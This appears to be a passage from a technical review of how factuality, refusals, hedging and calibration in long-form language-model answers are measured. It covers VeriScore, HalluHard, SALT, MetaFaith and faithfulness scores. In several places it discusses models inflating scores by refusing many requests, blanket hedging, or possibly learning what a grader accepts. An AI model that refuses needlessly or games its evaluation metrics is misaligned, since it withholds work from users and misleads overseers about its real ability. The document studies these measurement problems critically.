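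The choice of *K* affects which models do well. VeriScore sets it to the median number of claims in the responses of all the models being compared, so a model's score can fall because the other models write more. *K* was 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. Song and colleagues found that a newer version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and an older one 56.0, largely because the newer version wrote about 9 sentences per response instead of 16. They consider it debatable whether longer answers are always better.

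Recall up to *K* also counts how many supported claims an answer contains, regardless of which ones. A biography with twenty true details about Obama's schools would get full recall without mentioning that he was president. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that nobody can list every fact that an open-ended answer ought to contain. *Beyond Precision* (2026) partly addresses this by retrieving documents about the request, extracting the relevant facts, and measuring how many appear in the answer. This reveals some omissions, but the evaluator still needs a separate test to find out whether the model knew the missing facts.

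### Refusals and hedges

A refusal contains no factual claims to check, so every scoring method needs a special rule for it, and the rules in use are very different. Suppose we ask a model for ten biographies. It writes six, each with 15 supported claims out of 20, and says that it doesn't know enough about the other four people. Now suppose that it bluffs instead, and writes four more biographies with only 5 supported claims out of 20. With K = 20, the scores are:

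| Scoring method | What a refusal counts as | Score if the model refuses four | Score if it bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Left out of the average | 75% | 55% |
| Share of responses with no errors | Correct | 40% | 0% |
| F1@K | 0 | 45% | 55% |

F1@K rises when the model bluffs, even though the four extra biographies add 60 unsupported claims and only 20 supported ones. Counting refusals as correct instead rewards excessive refusal, because a model that refused every request would score 100%.

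Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, use the rule in the middle row and state that a refusal with no claims counts as correct. They trained Qwen3-4B to answer more reliably, and its share of correct responses on FActScore's biographies rose from 5% to 44%. A human check found that the trained model refused about 30% of the requests. If all of these refusals counted as correct, they make up about 30 of the 44 percentage points, and only about one in five of the biographies the model wrote was free of errors.

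That is still an improvement on one in twenty, and the share of individual claims that were correct rose from 29% to 76%. But the average number of claims per response fell from 16.6 to 8.0, so the model also had fewer chances to make an error. Much of the gain in the headline figure came from the model declining to write biographies, so someone reading only that figure could easily overestimate how much better the model had become at writing them.

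*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) scores refusals in the opposite way. It tests models trained to abstain when they are likely to be wrong, using F1@K, which gives a refusal zero whether or not the model knew the answer. Qwen3-8B's average score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 after this training. The model may well have become too cautious, but the drop doesn't show how many of its refusals were needless. An evaluator could avoid both problems by reporting refusals separately and checking what the model knows about the subjects it declined to discuss.

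These scores also don't account for hedges. FActScore's labels record whether a claim is supported or relevant, but not how certain it sounds. If a biography contains "I think Obama was born in 1963" and the extracted claim is "Obama was born in 1963", the model is penalized as much as if it had stated the year without hedging. If the year is right, the model gets full credit even if the hedge was unnecessary.

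Even an admission of ignorance can count as an error. Among Perplexity's unsupported claims, Min and colleagues list a statement that the life of Zamfir Arbore, a Romanian writer, is poorly documented. They attribute it to a failed search. The statement may be false about the historical record, but the reader also learns from it that the system found very little. To give credit for such warnings, an evaluator has to keep the hedge with the claim and rate how decisively the claim is stated, as the next section describes.

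### When the judge makes mistakes

Suppose an evaluator uses a judge model to check 100 claims, of which 10 are false. The judge catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones. On average it flags 9 false claims and 4.5 true ones, so the reported error rate is 13.5% instead of 10%, and a third of the flags are mistaken.

The size of this distortion depends on how accurate the tested model is:

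| True claim error rate | Reported rate | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.9% | 85% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |

The same judge exaggerates the errors of accurate models and slightly understates those of inaccurate ones. If *s* is the share of false claims that the judge catches and *f* is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags, an evaluator can estimate the true rate as

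(reported rate − f) / (s − f).

In the first example, this gives (0.135 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.10. To estimate *s* and *f*, the evaluator needs a sample checked by people. The evaluator should check each kind of subject separately, because a judge that relies on search results will probably flag more true claims about obscure people than about famous ones.

Judge errors matter more as models improve. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 models have reached claim error rates of about 1% on LongFact, even without a search tool. For the reported rate to be that low, the judge must rarely flag true claims on these well-documented topics. But if it flags even 0.5% of those claims, about half of its flags are mistakes.

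A judge whose average is accurate may still mark many individual claims wrongly, because its errors may cancel out. Min and colleagues compared two automatic judges that could look up Wikipedia passages. The ChatGPT judge marked individual claims more accurately, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones. It therefore marked an average of 65.1% of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies as supported, compared with 58.3% for human annotators. A judge based on the smaller model LLaMA made more mistakes, but they were more evenly balanced, and its average was 58.7%. Both judges ranked ChatGPT, InstructGPT and Perplexity correctly, but the LLaMA judge's averages were closer to the annotators' for ChatGPT and InstructGPT, and the ChatGPT judge's was closer for Perplexity. To check whether a model hedged its false claims, an evaluator would need a judge that marks individual claims accurately.

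### Why claims from one answer count for less

A test with 4,000 claims drawn from 200 responses provides far less information than a test with 4,000 independent claims. Right claims tend to cluster together within responses, as do wrong claims, as SLAQ's streaks showed.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, measures how much more alike claims from the same response are than claims from different responses. It is 0 if they are no more alike, and 1 if all the claims in a response are right or wrong together. With *n* claims in total and *m* in each response, the effective sample size is

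n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here *m* is 20, so a correlation of 0.2 gives 4,000 / (1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4,000 / 4.8, or about 833.

| Correlation | Effective number of claims |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,379 |
| 0.2 | 833 |
| 0.5 | 381 |
| 1 | 200 |

If the claim error rate is 10%, treating all 4,000 claims as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points. With an effective sample of 833, the margin is 2.0 points. A two-point difference between two models could therefore look convincing if the claims are assumed to be independent, even though chance could easily produce it.

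For the same total number of claims, evaluators get a more precise estimate by checking a few claims in many responses than many claims in a few. If the correlation between claims in the same response is 0.2, checking 4,000 claims spread evenly over 1,000 responses gives the same precision as checking 2,500 independent claims. Evaluators who don't know the correlation can estimate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling whole responses instead of individual claims.

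### HalluHard: long conversations with citations

HalluHard tests models on claims that are harder to verify than those in most biographies. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One is about the role of protein kinase inhibitors in treating cancer. A language model acts as the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

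The judge looks for each cited source and can read its full text, including PDFs, whereas SAFE uses only search extracts. A claim fails if the reference doesn't exist or has the wrong details, or if the source doesn't support what the model wrote. In Fan and colleagues' example, a model cites the real SimpleQA paper but says the benchmark covers time-sensitive knowledge, although its questions had to have answers that would not change.

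In coding, the judge fails a whole response if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. The coding figures are therefore shares of responses, while the others are shares of claims:

| Model | Legal cases | Research | Medical guidelines | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
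| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

These were leading models in late 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Even with web search, the best system failed on about 30% on average.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each subject other than coding and checked up to five claims per response, or up to 1,500 claims per subject. They describe this as enough for a reliable estimate, but up to 15 of those claims come from the same conversation. If claims within a conversation had a correlation of 0.2, 1,500 claims would provide about as much information as 395 independent ones. The margin of error for GPT-5.2's legal result would then be about 4.7 points instead of 2.4. Its higher rate with web search, 35.6% compared with 33.5%, is therefore no evidence that searching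 made it worse.

On research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately:

| Model | Reference fails | Content fails | Reference is sound but content fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |

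The last column subtracts the failed references from the overall failure rate. With web search, GPT-5.2 invented far fewer references, but nearly as many of its claims as before cited a real source that didn't support them. For Claude, that share halved. Fan and colleagues suggest the models differed partly because they couldn't open PDFs from the search results, and GPT cited more research papers while Claude cited more encyclopedias. A real source that doesn't support the claim is harder for a reader to notice than an invented paper, because the link works and the title fits the topic.

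HalluHard's failure rate can include true statements, because a statement fails if the model attributes it to the wrong source. Without search, the model has to remember both the fact and where it appeared. Someone might know that a drug blocks a certain enzyme without remembering which guideline mentions it. An honest model could state the fact and admit that it can't recall a source. But the judge starts by extracting only claims that come with a reference, so the score leaves out such a statement, along with any false statement that has no citation.

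The judge also matches human annotators less often on content than on references. On about 120 claims from ten responses, it agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content, compared with 94.0% and 81.8% for SAFE. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content verdicts, so some of these claims are hard for people to judge too.

On subjects that required citations, failure rates tended to rise in later turns. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, which suggests the models were building on their own mistakes. In coding, failure rates fell as conversations moved from broad requests to narrow fixes.

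Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about invented or very obscure things, such as fictitious papers and works by little-known artists. The models abstained much more often on these questions than in the long conversations, and more often on invented items than on obscure ones. The short and long questions covered different facts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Still, a model that often says "I don't know" to a short question may not say it when asked for a detailed answer with citations.

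### Confidence in long answers

A reader who knew how confident the model was in each claim could check only the doubtful ones. A single score for the whole response doesn't show which claims are doubtful, and it is also ambiguous. As *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) points out, "70%" could mean a 70% chance that everything is right, or that 70% of the answer is right.

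*LitCab* (2023) describes an early way to score each claim. A language model extracts the claims. The evaluator then combines the probabilities of the tokens that express each claim and compares the result with whether the claim is true. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) used this kind of test and found that models are less well calibrated on individual claims in long answers.

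The largest recent benchmark, *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026), marks only the final answer. It contains 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions from up to 20 models. The responses are long because the models reason in writing before they answer. The paper compares four measures of confidence: the model's stated confidence, the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false, its combined token probabilities, and the agreement between the final answers of ten samples.

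Only agreement was well calibrated, while stated confidence clustered at a few high values and had little relation to accuracy in most models. The 685,000 responses come from only 250 questions in each of seven datasets, so the results are less certain than you might expect from the total. However, the pattern appeared across models from five developers.

Evaluators can check a biography by measuring how many sampled biographies support each claim, since agreement on a final answer can't show which sentence is false. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) identifies a weakness in this method. In its example, a model gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then generates a life story to match. Other samples contain similar stories, so the claims look consistent, but the model's answers vary when the researchers ask only about the profession.

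Their method therefore turns each claim into up to three short questions, and the model answers them several times without seeing the biography. The score is 1 if none of these answers contradict the biography, and falls towards 0 as more of them do. GPT-4o averaged 0.93 on FActScore's biographies and 0.97 on LongFact, while a Mistral model averaged 0.68 and 0.91. The models seem to have invented more about obscure people than about familiar topics. However, a model can recall a fact in one format but not in another, so a contradiction doesn't prove that the model invented the claim. The test also covers only the requests that a model agreed to answer.

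### Exact labels in SALT

All the claim-by-claim tests so far rely on verdicts that may be wrong. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, avoid this with SALT, a benchmark of generated tasks that each have exactly one right answer. The six main tasks are two kinds of matrix calculation, predicting a computer program's output, working out which logical statements are true, listing all the words of a certain type in a passage, and swapping A with T and C with G in a DNA sequence. Code computes the right answer in advance and marks each part of the model's answer by exact match, so no judge is needed.

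Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models. They estimated confidence mainly from token probabilities and measured how well it separated correct parts of an answer from incorrect ones. For many models, the AUROC within a single answer was between 0.45 and 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. Pooling parts from many answers can hide this, because a model that is confident about easy matrices and unsure about hard ones may get a good pooled score even if its confidence doesn't indicate which numbers in a given matrix are wrong. Confidence was more informative about whole lines, such as a row of a matrix, than about single entries.

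Reasoning before answering, or training a model to reason, raised accuracy by 78% and lowered calibration error by 61% relative to otherwise identical models. Calibration improved because accuracy rose closer to the models' high confidence. But AUROC fell by 23%, meaning that the reasoning models' confidence was a poorer guide to where their errors were.

SALT also provides better evidence than SLAQ's streaks that one error leads to another. Amit and colleagues took models' partial answers to the DNA task, changed some of the earlier letters, and had the model write the next one again. The prompt and the correct next letter stayed the same, so differences in topic can't explain the results. Adding errors made the model more likely to get the next letter wrong, and correcting errors helped, but less. Accuracy also fell as answers got longer, but nearly all of the drop had occurred by about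 the 67th letter. It is less clear whether errors spread the same way when a model recalls facts, because the DNA task requires only careful copying.

Exact labels still depend on a marking rule. SALT compares each part of the response with the part in the same position in the answer. If a model skips one letter of a DNA sequence, most of the letters after it will count as wrong even if the model converted them correctly. Amit and colleagues tried a more flexible rule, which changed the results on some tasks, but they consider strict matching more realistic.

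The larger drawback is a lack of realism. Models solving a matrix problem have all the information they need, so their errors are slips in calculation rather than gaps in knowledge. They don't choose which facts to include, and the format gives them no way to hedge a doubtful entry or leave it blank without disturbing the rest. When Amit and colleagues ranked confidence measures by how well they worked, the ranking on SALT agreed fairly well with the ranking on AIME, a mathematics competition, but only weakly with the ranking on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. SALT is therefore a good test of whether a model can locate its mistakes in a long calculation, but a weak test of whether it knows which claims in a biography are doubtful.

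### Training models to leave out doubtful claims

Luo and colleagues try to use confidence to improve the answer. Their method, calibration-aware generation, trains a model to label each step of its written reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then write an answer based on the reliable ones. To make training examples, they checked each reasoning step with VeriScore and labelled it by the share of its claims that search results supported. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer, removing or toning down anything based on unreliable steps. In a sample of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average share of supported claims from 68% to 80%.

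The table gives average F1@K scores on five benchmarks of long answers:

| Model | Original | Trained to abstain | Trained with reliability labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 37.9 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 30.2 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 44.2 | 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 24.2 | 71.8 |

Further training with guidance from a stronger model raised the two smallest Qwen models to 66.1 and 70.6. F1@K also penalises answers with too few supported claims, so the gains don't come only from saying less. Removing individual doubtful claims suits long answers better than refusing the whole request, since a model that is unsure of someone's birthplace may know a lot about their career.

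VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may come from learning what VeriScore accepts. But models trained directly to raise their VeriScore had the same advantage and scored lower, at 65.2 for Qwen3-8B and 68.0 for Llama.

The labels also record only whether search results supported a step, so they don't measure how sure the model was of it. A model could learn to leave out obscure facts it knows well, because searches seldom confirm them. Some answers after training hedge doubtful claims instead of removing them, but VeriScore has no separate label for hedged claims, so these results can't show whether the wording matches the model's confidence.

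## Measuring whether hedges match the model's confidence

Claim-by-claim checking gives the same mark to "Obama was born in Honolulu" and "Obama was probably born in Honolulu". To find out whether "probably" was the right word, an evaluator has to measure how certain the sentence sounds and how confident the model is, on the same scale. In 2024, Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure both and a score that compares them. Most later work on hedging builds on their proposal.

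### Turning hedges into a score

The first number is decisiveness. A judge model, given a few rated examples, rates how decisive each claim is from its wording alone. The rating can separate "almost certainly" from "I'm really not sure, but perhaps", while UNCLE's labels are the same for every hedge. To check the ratings, Yona and colleagues rewrote 100 answers to include phrases such as "highly likely". The judge's ratings generally agreed with a survey in which people gave the probability each phrase suggested to them.

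The second number is intrinsic confidence, measured here as the share of 20 new answers to the same question that don't contradict the claim. If 14 of them contradict it, the model's confidence in it is 0.3.

Faithfulness is 1 minus the average gap between the two numbers. For a response with *n* claims,

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) × Σ |decisiveness − confidence|.

Suppose a short biography of Obama makes three claims:

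| Claim | Decisiveness | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was born in Honolulu. | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| His first job was almost certainly in a bookshop. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| There's an even chance that he met Michelle in 1989. | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.7, so the average gap is about 0.23 and faithfulness is about 0.77. Nearly all of the loss comes from the claim about the bookshop. If the biography had seven more claims with no gap, its score would rise to 0.93, even though that claim would be just as misleading. Evaluators of long answers should therefore look at the largest gaps as well as the average.

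Yona and colleagues tested only short answers with one claim each. In longer answers, the samples may not mention the claim. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) handles this by asking the judge whether each sample supports the claim. In the confidence score, "yes" counts as 1, "n/a" as 0.5 and "no" as 0.

The choice of rule can determine whether a flat statement looks perfectly faithful or badly overconfident. Suppose 4 of 20 sampled biographies mention the bookshop and the other 16 don't mention any first job. Under the 2024 rule, the claim's confidence is 1.0 because no sample contradicts it. Under the newer rule, it is 0.6 if the judge answers "n/a" for those 16 samples, and 0.2 if it answers "no" because they don't support the claim.

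Decisiveness ratings are also noisy. Liu and colleagues tested several judges and sets of instructions on 300 hedged short answers. Ratings from the best combination had a correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, and the correlation was similar on 800 texts of various lengths. With the 2024 instructions and judge, the correlation on the short answers was only 0.21. This casts some doubt on the earlier scores for hedged answers, but less on the scores for unhedged answers, which are easier to rate.

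### Giving each level of confidence equal weight

A plain average of faithfulness depends heavily on how often the model is unsure. Suppose a model asserts 100 claims without hedging, with a confidence of 1.0 in 90 of them and 0.2 in the other 10. The first 90 each score 1.0 and the other 10 each score 0.2, so the model gets a high average of 0.92 even though it never hedged a claim it was unsure of. Weighting the two confidence levels equally gives (1.0 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.60.

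Yona and colleagues extend this idea to the whole confidence scale by sorting answers into ten bins by confidence, averaging the faithfulness in each bin, and then averaging the bins. They call the result conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). If a model states every answer without hedging, the faithfulness of each answer equals the model's confidence in it, so the model scores about 0.5 when every bin contains answers. They use 0.5 as the baseline for a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence.

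However, a model can score well above 0.5 while ignoring its confidence. If it gives every answer the same decisiveness *d*, and its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, then

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2.

| Decisiveness of every answer | cMFG |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |

A model that adds "maybe, maybe not" to everything would score 0.75, even though its hedges would be useless because they would be the same whether its confidence was high or low. A model whose decisiveness is random between 0 and 1 would still score about 0.67. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 for random decisiveness, but that holds only if every value is either 0 or 1.

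A rise in cMFG from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore mean that a model hedges the claims it is less sure of, or just that it hedges more. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by also reporting the correlation between decisiveness and confidence, which is zero when a model's hedges are unrelated to its confidence.

### How models score

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on PopQA, which asks about many obscure people and things, and Natural Questions, which contains real users' questions. Without an instruction about uncertainty, the models hedged none of their answers, although they were often unsure. Their cMFG ranged from 0.52 to 0.57.

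Telling the models to hedge uncertain answers helped some of them. Gemini Ultra rose from 0.54 to 0.70 on PopQA, the highest score in the study, but reached only 0.59 on Natural Questions. Giving the models sample answers also had mixed results on PopQA, raising GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowering Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53. In the two best cases that the paper plots, decisiveness and confidence were only weakly correlated, so the models still hedged some answers they were sure of and asserted some they were unsure of.

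Telling the models to hedge also raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 1% to 10%. These refusals don't count towards cMFG, so if the models declined the questions they were least sure of, the score leaves out some of their most honest replies.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test on a much larger scale, with 16 models and ten datasets that included science, mathematics and reading as well as factual questions. Without an instruction to hedge, average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. With the best of several prompts for each model and dataset, averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62. The exact wording of the instruction made little difference.

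Some of the individual scores look wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 0.00 on HaluEval, a test of detecting hallucinations, and the open model Tulu 3 8B scores 0.14 on a set of science questions. If all ten bins contain answers, cMFG can't fall below about 0.2, even for a model that states its guesses without hedging and fully hedges what it knows. So some bins must have been empty, and these scores depend on how the calculation treats empty bins.

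This also affects one of the paper's main conclusions, that two methods for matching confidence to accuracy greatly reduce faithfulness. Liu and colleagues report scores of 0.10 to 0.29 for these methods, but most of those scores are below the minimum possible with ten filled bins. The methods may still reduce faithfulness, but the size of the drop is doubtful.

*MetaFaith* is also the name of the paper's remedy, a set of prompts based on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The most effective ones tell the model that it is good at sensing its own uncertainty and give examples of hedging phrases. To find out which part helped, Liu and colleagues removed the claim about self-knowledge and kept the examples. The table gives the better result from two sets of prompts, each written by a different language model:

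| Model, on PopQA | Simple instruction to hedge | Examples of hedges only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The claim about self-knowledge helped, but the examples account for at least half of each gain. None of the scores exceeds the 0.75 a model could get by half-hedging everything. People preferred the new responses to those from the simple instruction 83% of the time, so the prompts seem to produce hedges that readers like, though readers can like a hedge that has little to do with the model's confidence.

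Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimate that current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7. This is a summary estimate in a position paper, without a new experiment to support it. They take the range to mean that models' words are weakly aligned with their confidence, but a model could also get these scores with no alignment at all. The correlations in *MetaFaith* support the more pessimistic reading, though only indirectly, because they compare whole datasets rather than individual claims. For 15 of the 16 models, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence across datasets was between −0.22 and 0.40.

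### Whether hedges have a consistent meaning

All these scores are based on how people interpret hedges. But if a model consistently used "perhaps" when it was 90% confident, a user who learned this could still rely on the word. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests for this weaker kind of consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets.

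They define a hedge's marker internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it, calculated separately for each model and dataset. If "I think" appears in four sentences in which the model's intrinsic confidence is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, its marker internal confidence is 0.75. They also calculate an average for sentences without a hedge, treating them as a separate group. They prompted models to use at most one hedge per sentence, and their analysis excludes hedges that a model used fewer than ten times.

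A model's average confidence when it used a hedge on one set of questions predicted its confidence fairly well when it used the same hedge on other questions from the same dataset, with a typical error of 0.08 to 0.16 depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. The same phrase also tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate. The meaning of "I think" in a model's answers about science would therefore have to be worked out again for its answers about law.

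The error can be small even when a model's hedges are uninformative. If a model is about 90% confident in nearly everything, the average for any phrase will be about 90% and will predict its confidence well, but readers will learn nothing from the choice of phrase. This seems to partly explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest error. The averages for its different hedges were among the closest together, with a standard deviation of 8% of their mean, compared with 8% to 29% for the other models.

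The order of the hedges at first looks more stable. Liu and Cohan ranked each model's hedges by their average confidence and compared the rankings across datasets. A rank correlation of 1 means the order is always the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated. Eleven of the 13 models reached at least 0.68. But these rankings include unhedged sentences, and removing them changed the result for most models:

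| Model | Rank correlation with unhedged sentences | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.88 | 0.27 |

One entry that always holds the same rank can make a short ranking look much more consistent than it is. Suppose a model's unhedged sentences always rank first, but the order of its three hedges is random from one dataset to the next. The average rank correlation between datasets would be 0.6 for all four entries, but 0 for the three hedges alone.

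For most of these models, then, whether the model hedges is more informative than which hedge it chooses. UNCLE's yes-or-no treatment of hedging may therefore lose less information than it seems to, and a judge that rates "likely" above "possibly" may be measuring a difference that the model doesn't use consistently.

Liu and Cohan also tried a metacognitive prompt from the *MetaFaith* work on four models. The averages for different hedges moved closer together in all four, with the spread falling from 29% to 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. We would expect the averages to move apart if such prompts taught models to choose their hedges more carefully. The result is consistent with the suspicion that some of the gain in cMFG comes from models hedging more in general.

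### Hedges in written reasoning

Reasoning models often write thousands of words before they answer, and users may treat that text as a sign of how carefully the model has considered a problem. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, scored each step of this reasoning for decisiveness and confidence, using seven models and five question sets of varying difficulty in mathematics, science, law and other subjects.

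Repeated sampling doesn't work well on whole chains of reasoning, because two attempts at a problem may have different steps in a different order. Gani and colleagues instead kept the text up to a given step and had the model write the next part ten times. Their first measure of confidence is the share of these continuations that are consistent with the original step. The second is high when the model puts most of its probability on a few tokens. The third also uses the model's internal activity and carries over some of the uncertainty from earlier steps.

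The measures gave quite different pictures of the same text. Across whole chains of reasoning, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.63 with token probabilities and 0.10 with resampling. They even disagreed about which of two models was more faithful:

| Model | Resampling | Token probabilities | Internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

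These scores use a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of confidence that a model's answers fall in. This avoids empty bins, but the old baseline no longer applies. A model whose confidence is always between 0.9 and 1.0 could state everything without hedging and score about 0.95. The scores in the table are therefore not evidence that reasoning models are more faithful than other models, which score 0.5–0.7.

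Gani and colleagues made a more useful comparison, between Llama-3.1-8B and a version of it that other researchers had trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 in the original to 0.46 in the trained version, while confidence based on token probabilities rose slightly. Faithfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.60. A Qwen model changed in a similar way. The trained models wrote more hesitations and corrections, which made them sound less confident than their token probabilities indicated.

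Whether this is a failure of honesty is debatable. "Wait, is that right?" in the middle of a calculation may prompt the model to check a step, as a person might mutter while working, and need not be meant for the reader. The study scores the reasoning steps rather than the final answer, so a model could hesitate throughout and still state its conclusion with appropriate confidence. Prompts like those in *MetaFaith* raised accuracy but barely changed faithfulness, which suggests that the reasoning is harder to influence than a short answer.

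### Judging a hedge by what the reader learns

Faithfulness measures whether a model's words match its own confidence. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead compares the words with the truth, based on what a reader concludes from them. In the paper's example, a doctor reads a patient's case report written by a model and later has to decide what condition the patient has. The report succeeds if the doctor can give accurate probabilities for the possible conditions.

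A model is linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts that the reader makes from its text are calibrated. Answers that the reader judges 60% likely should be right 60% of the time. Evaluators then don't have to score every sentence. A long answer may contain dozens of hedges, some of them conflicting, but the reader's forecast on a given question reflects their combined effect.

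Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B towards this goal. They first sampled many paragraphs in response to the same request and had another model summarise them, with a statement of confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named one band and 5% named another, the summary would mention both, with much more confidence in the first. They then trained Llama to write such summaries directly.

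The second stage uses reinforcement learning. A simulated reader sees the paragraph and a related question and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Suppose that an answer is right 60% of the time. The average reward for text that leads the reader to a forecast of *p* is

0.6 × ln(p) + 0.4 × ln(1 − p).

The average reward is −0.67 when the forecast is 60%, −0.69 when it is 50% and −0.98 when it is 90%. Overconfidence is penalised heavily because the reward falls steeply when the reader has almost ruled out the right answer. The reward is also higher for text that helps the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, so a model that can tell them apart gains nothing by attaching "60%" to everything.

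In tests with human and simulated readers, the trained model was about as accurate as versions of Llama trained for factual accuracy, and much better calibrated. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions, and to biographies, which were not part of the training. This is stronger evidence about long answers than most work on faithfulness offers, although the model is now old and small.

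The two stages have different targets, as in EliCal's training. The first stage's target is close to faithfulness, while the second stage adjusts the model's wording based on which answers are correct.

The definition also depends on who is reading. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out that people take the same hedge to mean different probabilities. They therefore represent a statement's perceived confidence as a distribution, with an average and a measure of how closely readers agree. Two hedges could both average 65%, one because everyone reads it that way and the other because some readers take it to mean "almost certain" and others "a coin toss". A single decisiveness score can't distinguish between them. In practice, Yeh and colleagues use language models as the readers when building their list of hedges.

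Their paper also uses "faithfulness" for a different quantity, which measures how surprised readers would be to learn whether the statement is true, with a heavier penalty when the readers agreed with one another. A false statement that sounds certain therefore counts as unfaithful, even if the model is confident in it. Anyone comparing "faithfulness" scores from different papers has to check whether each score is measured against the model's confidence or against the truth.

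### Choosing between the two targets

The two targets come apart when a model's confidence is a poor guide to the truth. In the first row below, the model has what looks like a stable false belief:

| Obama's year of birth in repeated samples | What the model writes | Does the wording match its confidence? | Does the reader get a good forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1963" every time | "He was born in 1963." | Yes | No, the reader is sure of a false date |
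| "1961" in half, other years in the rest | "There's an even chance that it was 1961." | Yes | Yes, if such claims are true half the time |
| "1961" every time | "I'm about 70% sure that it was 1961." | No, the model never wavers | Yes, if such claims are true 70% of the time |

A model could be perfectly faithful and still badly calibrated if it has many firm false beliefs and states them flatly. Its readers would then be nearly certain of many things that are untrue. One false date wouldn't be enough to make a model badly calibrated.

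In their 2026 position paper, Yona and colleagues argue that models should aim for faithfulness because it is achievable. A model only needs to detect how confident it is and choose words to match. Hedging every error would require it to identify which of its answers are wrong, and they doubt that models can ever do this reliably. They call the confident errors that a faithful model would still make "honest mistakes". Developers can reduce these only by giving models more knowledge.

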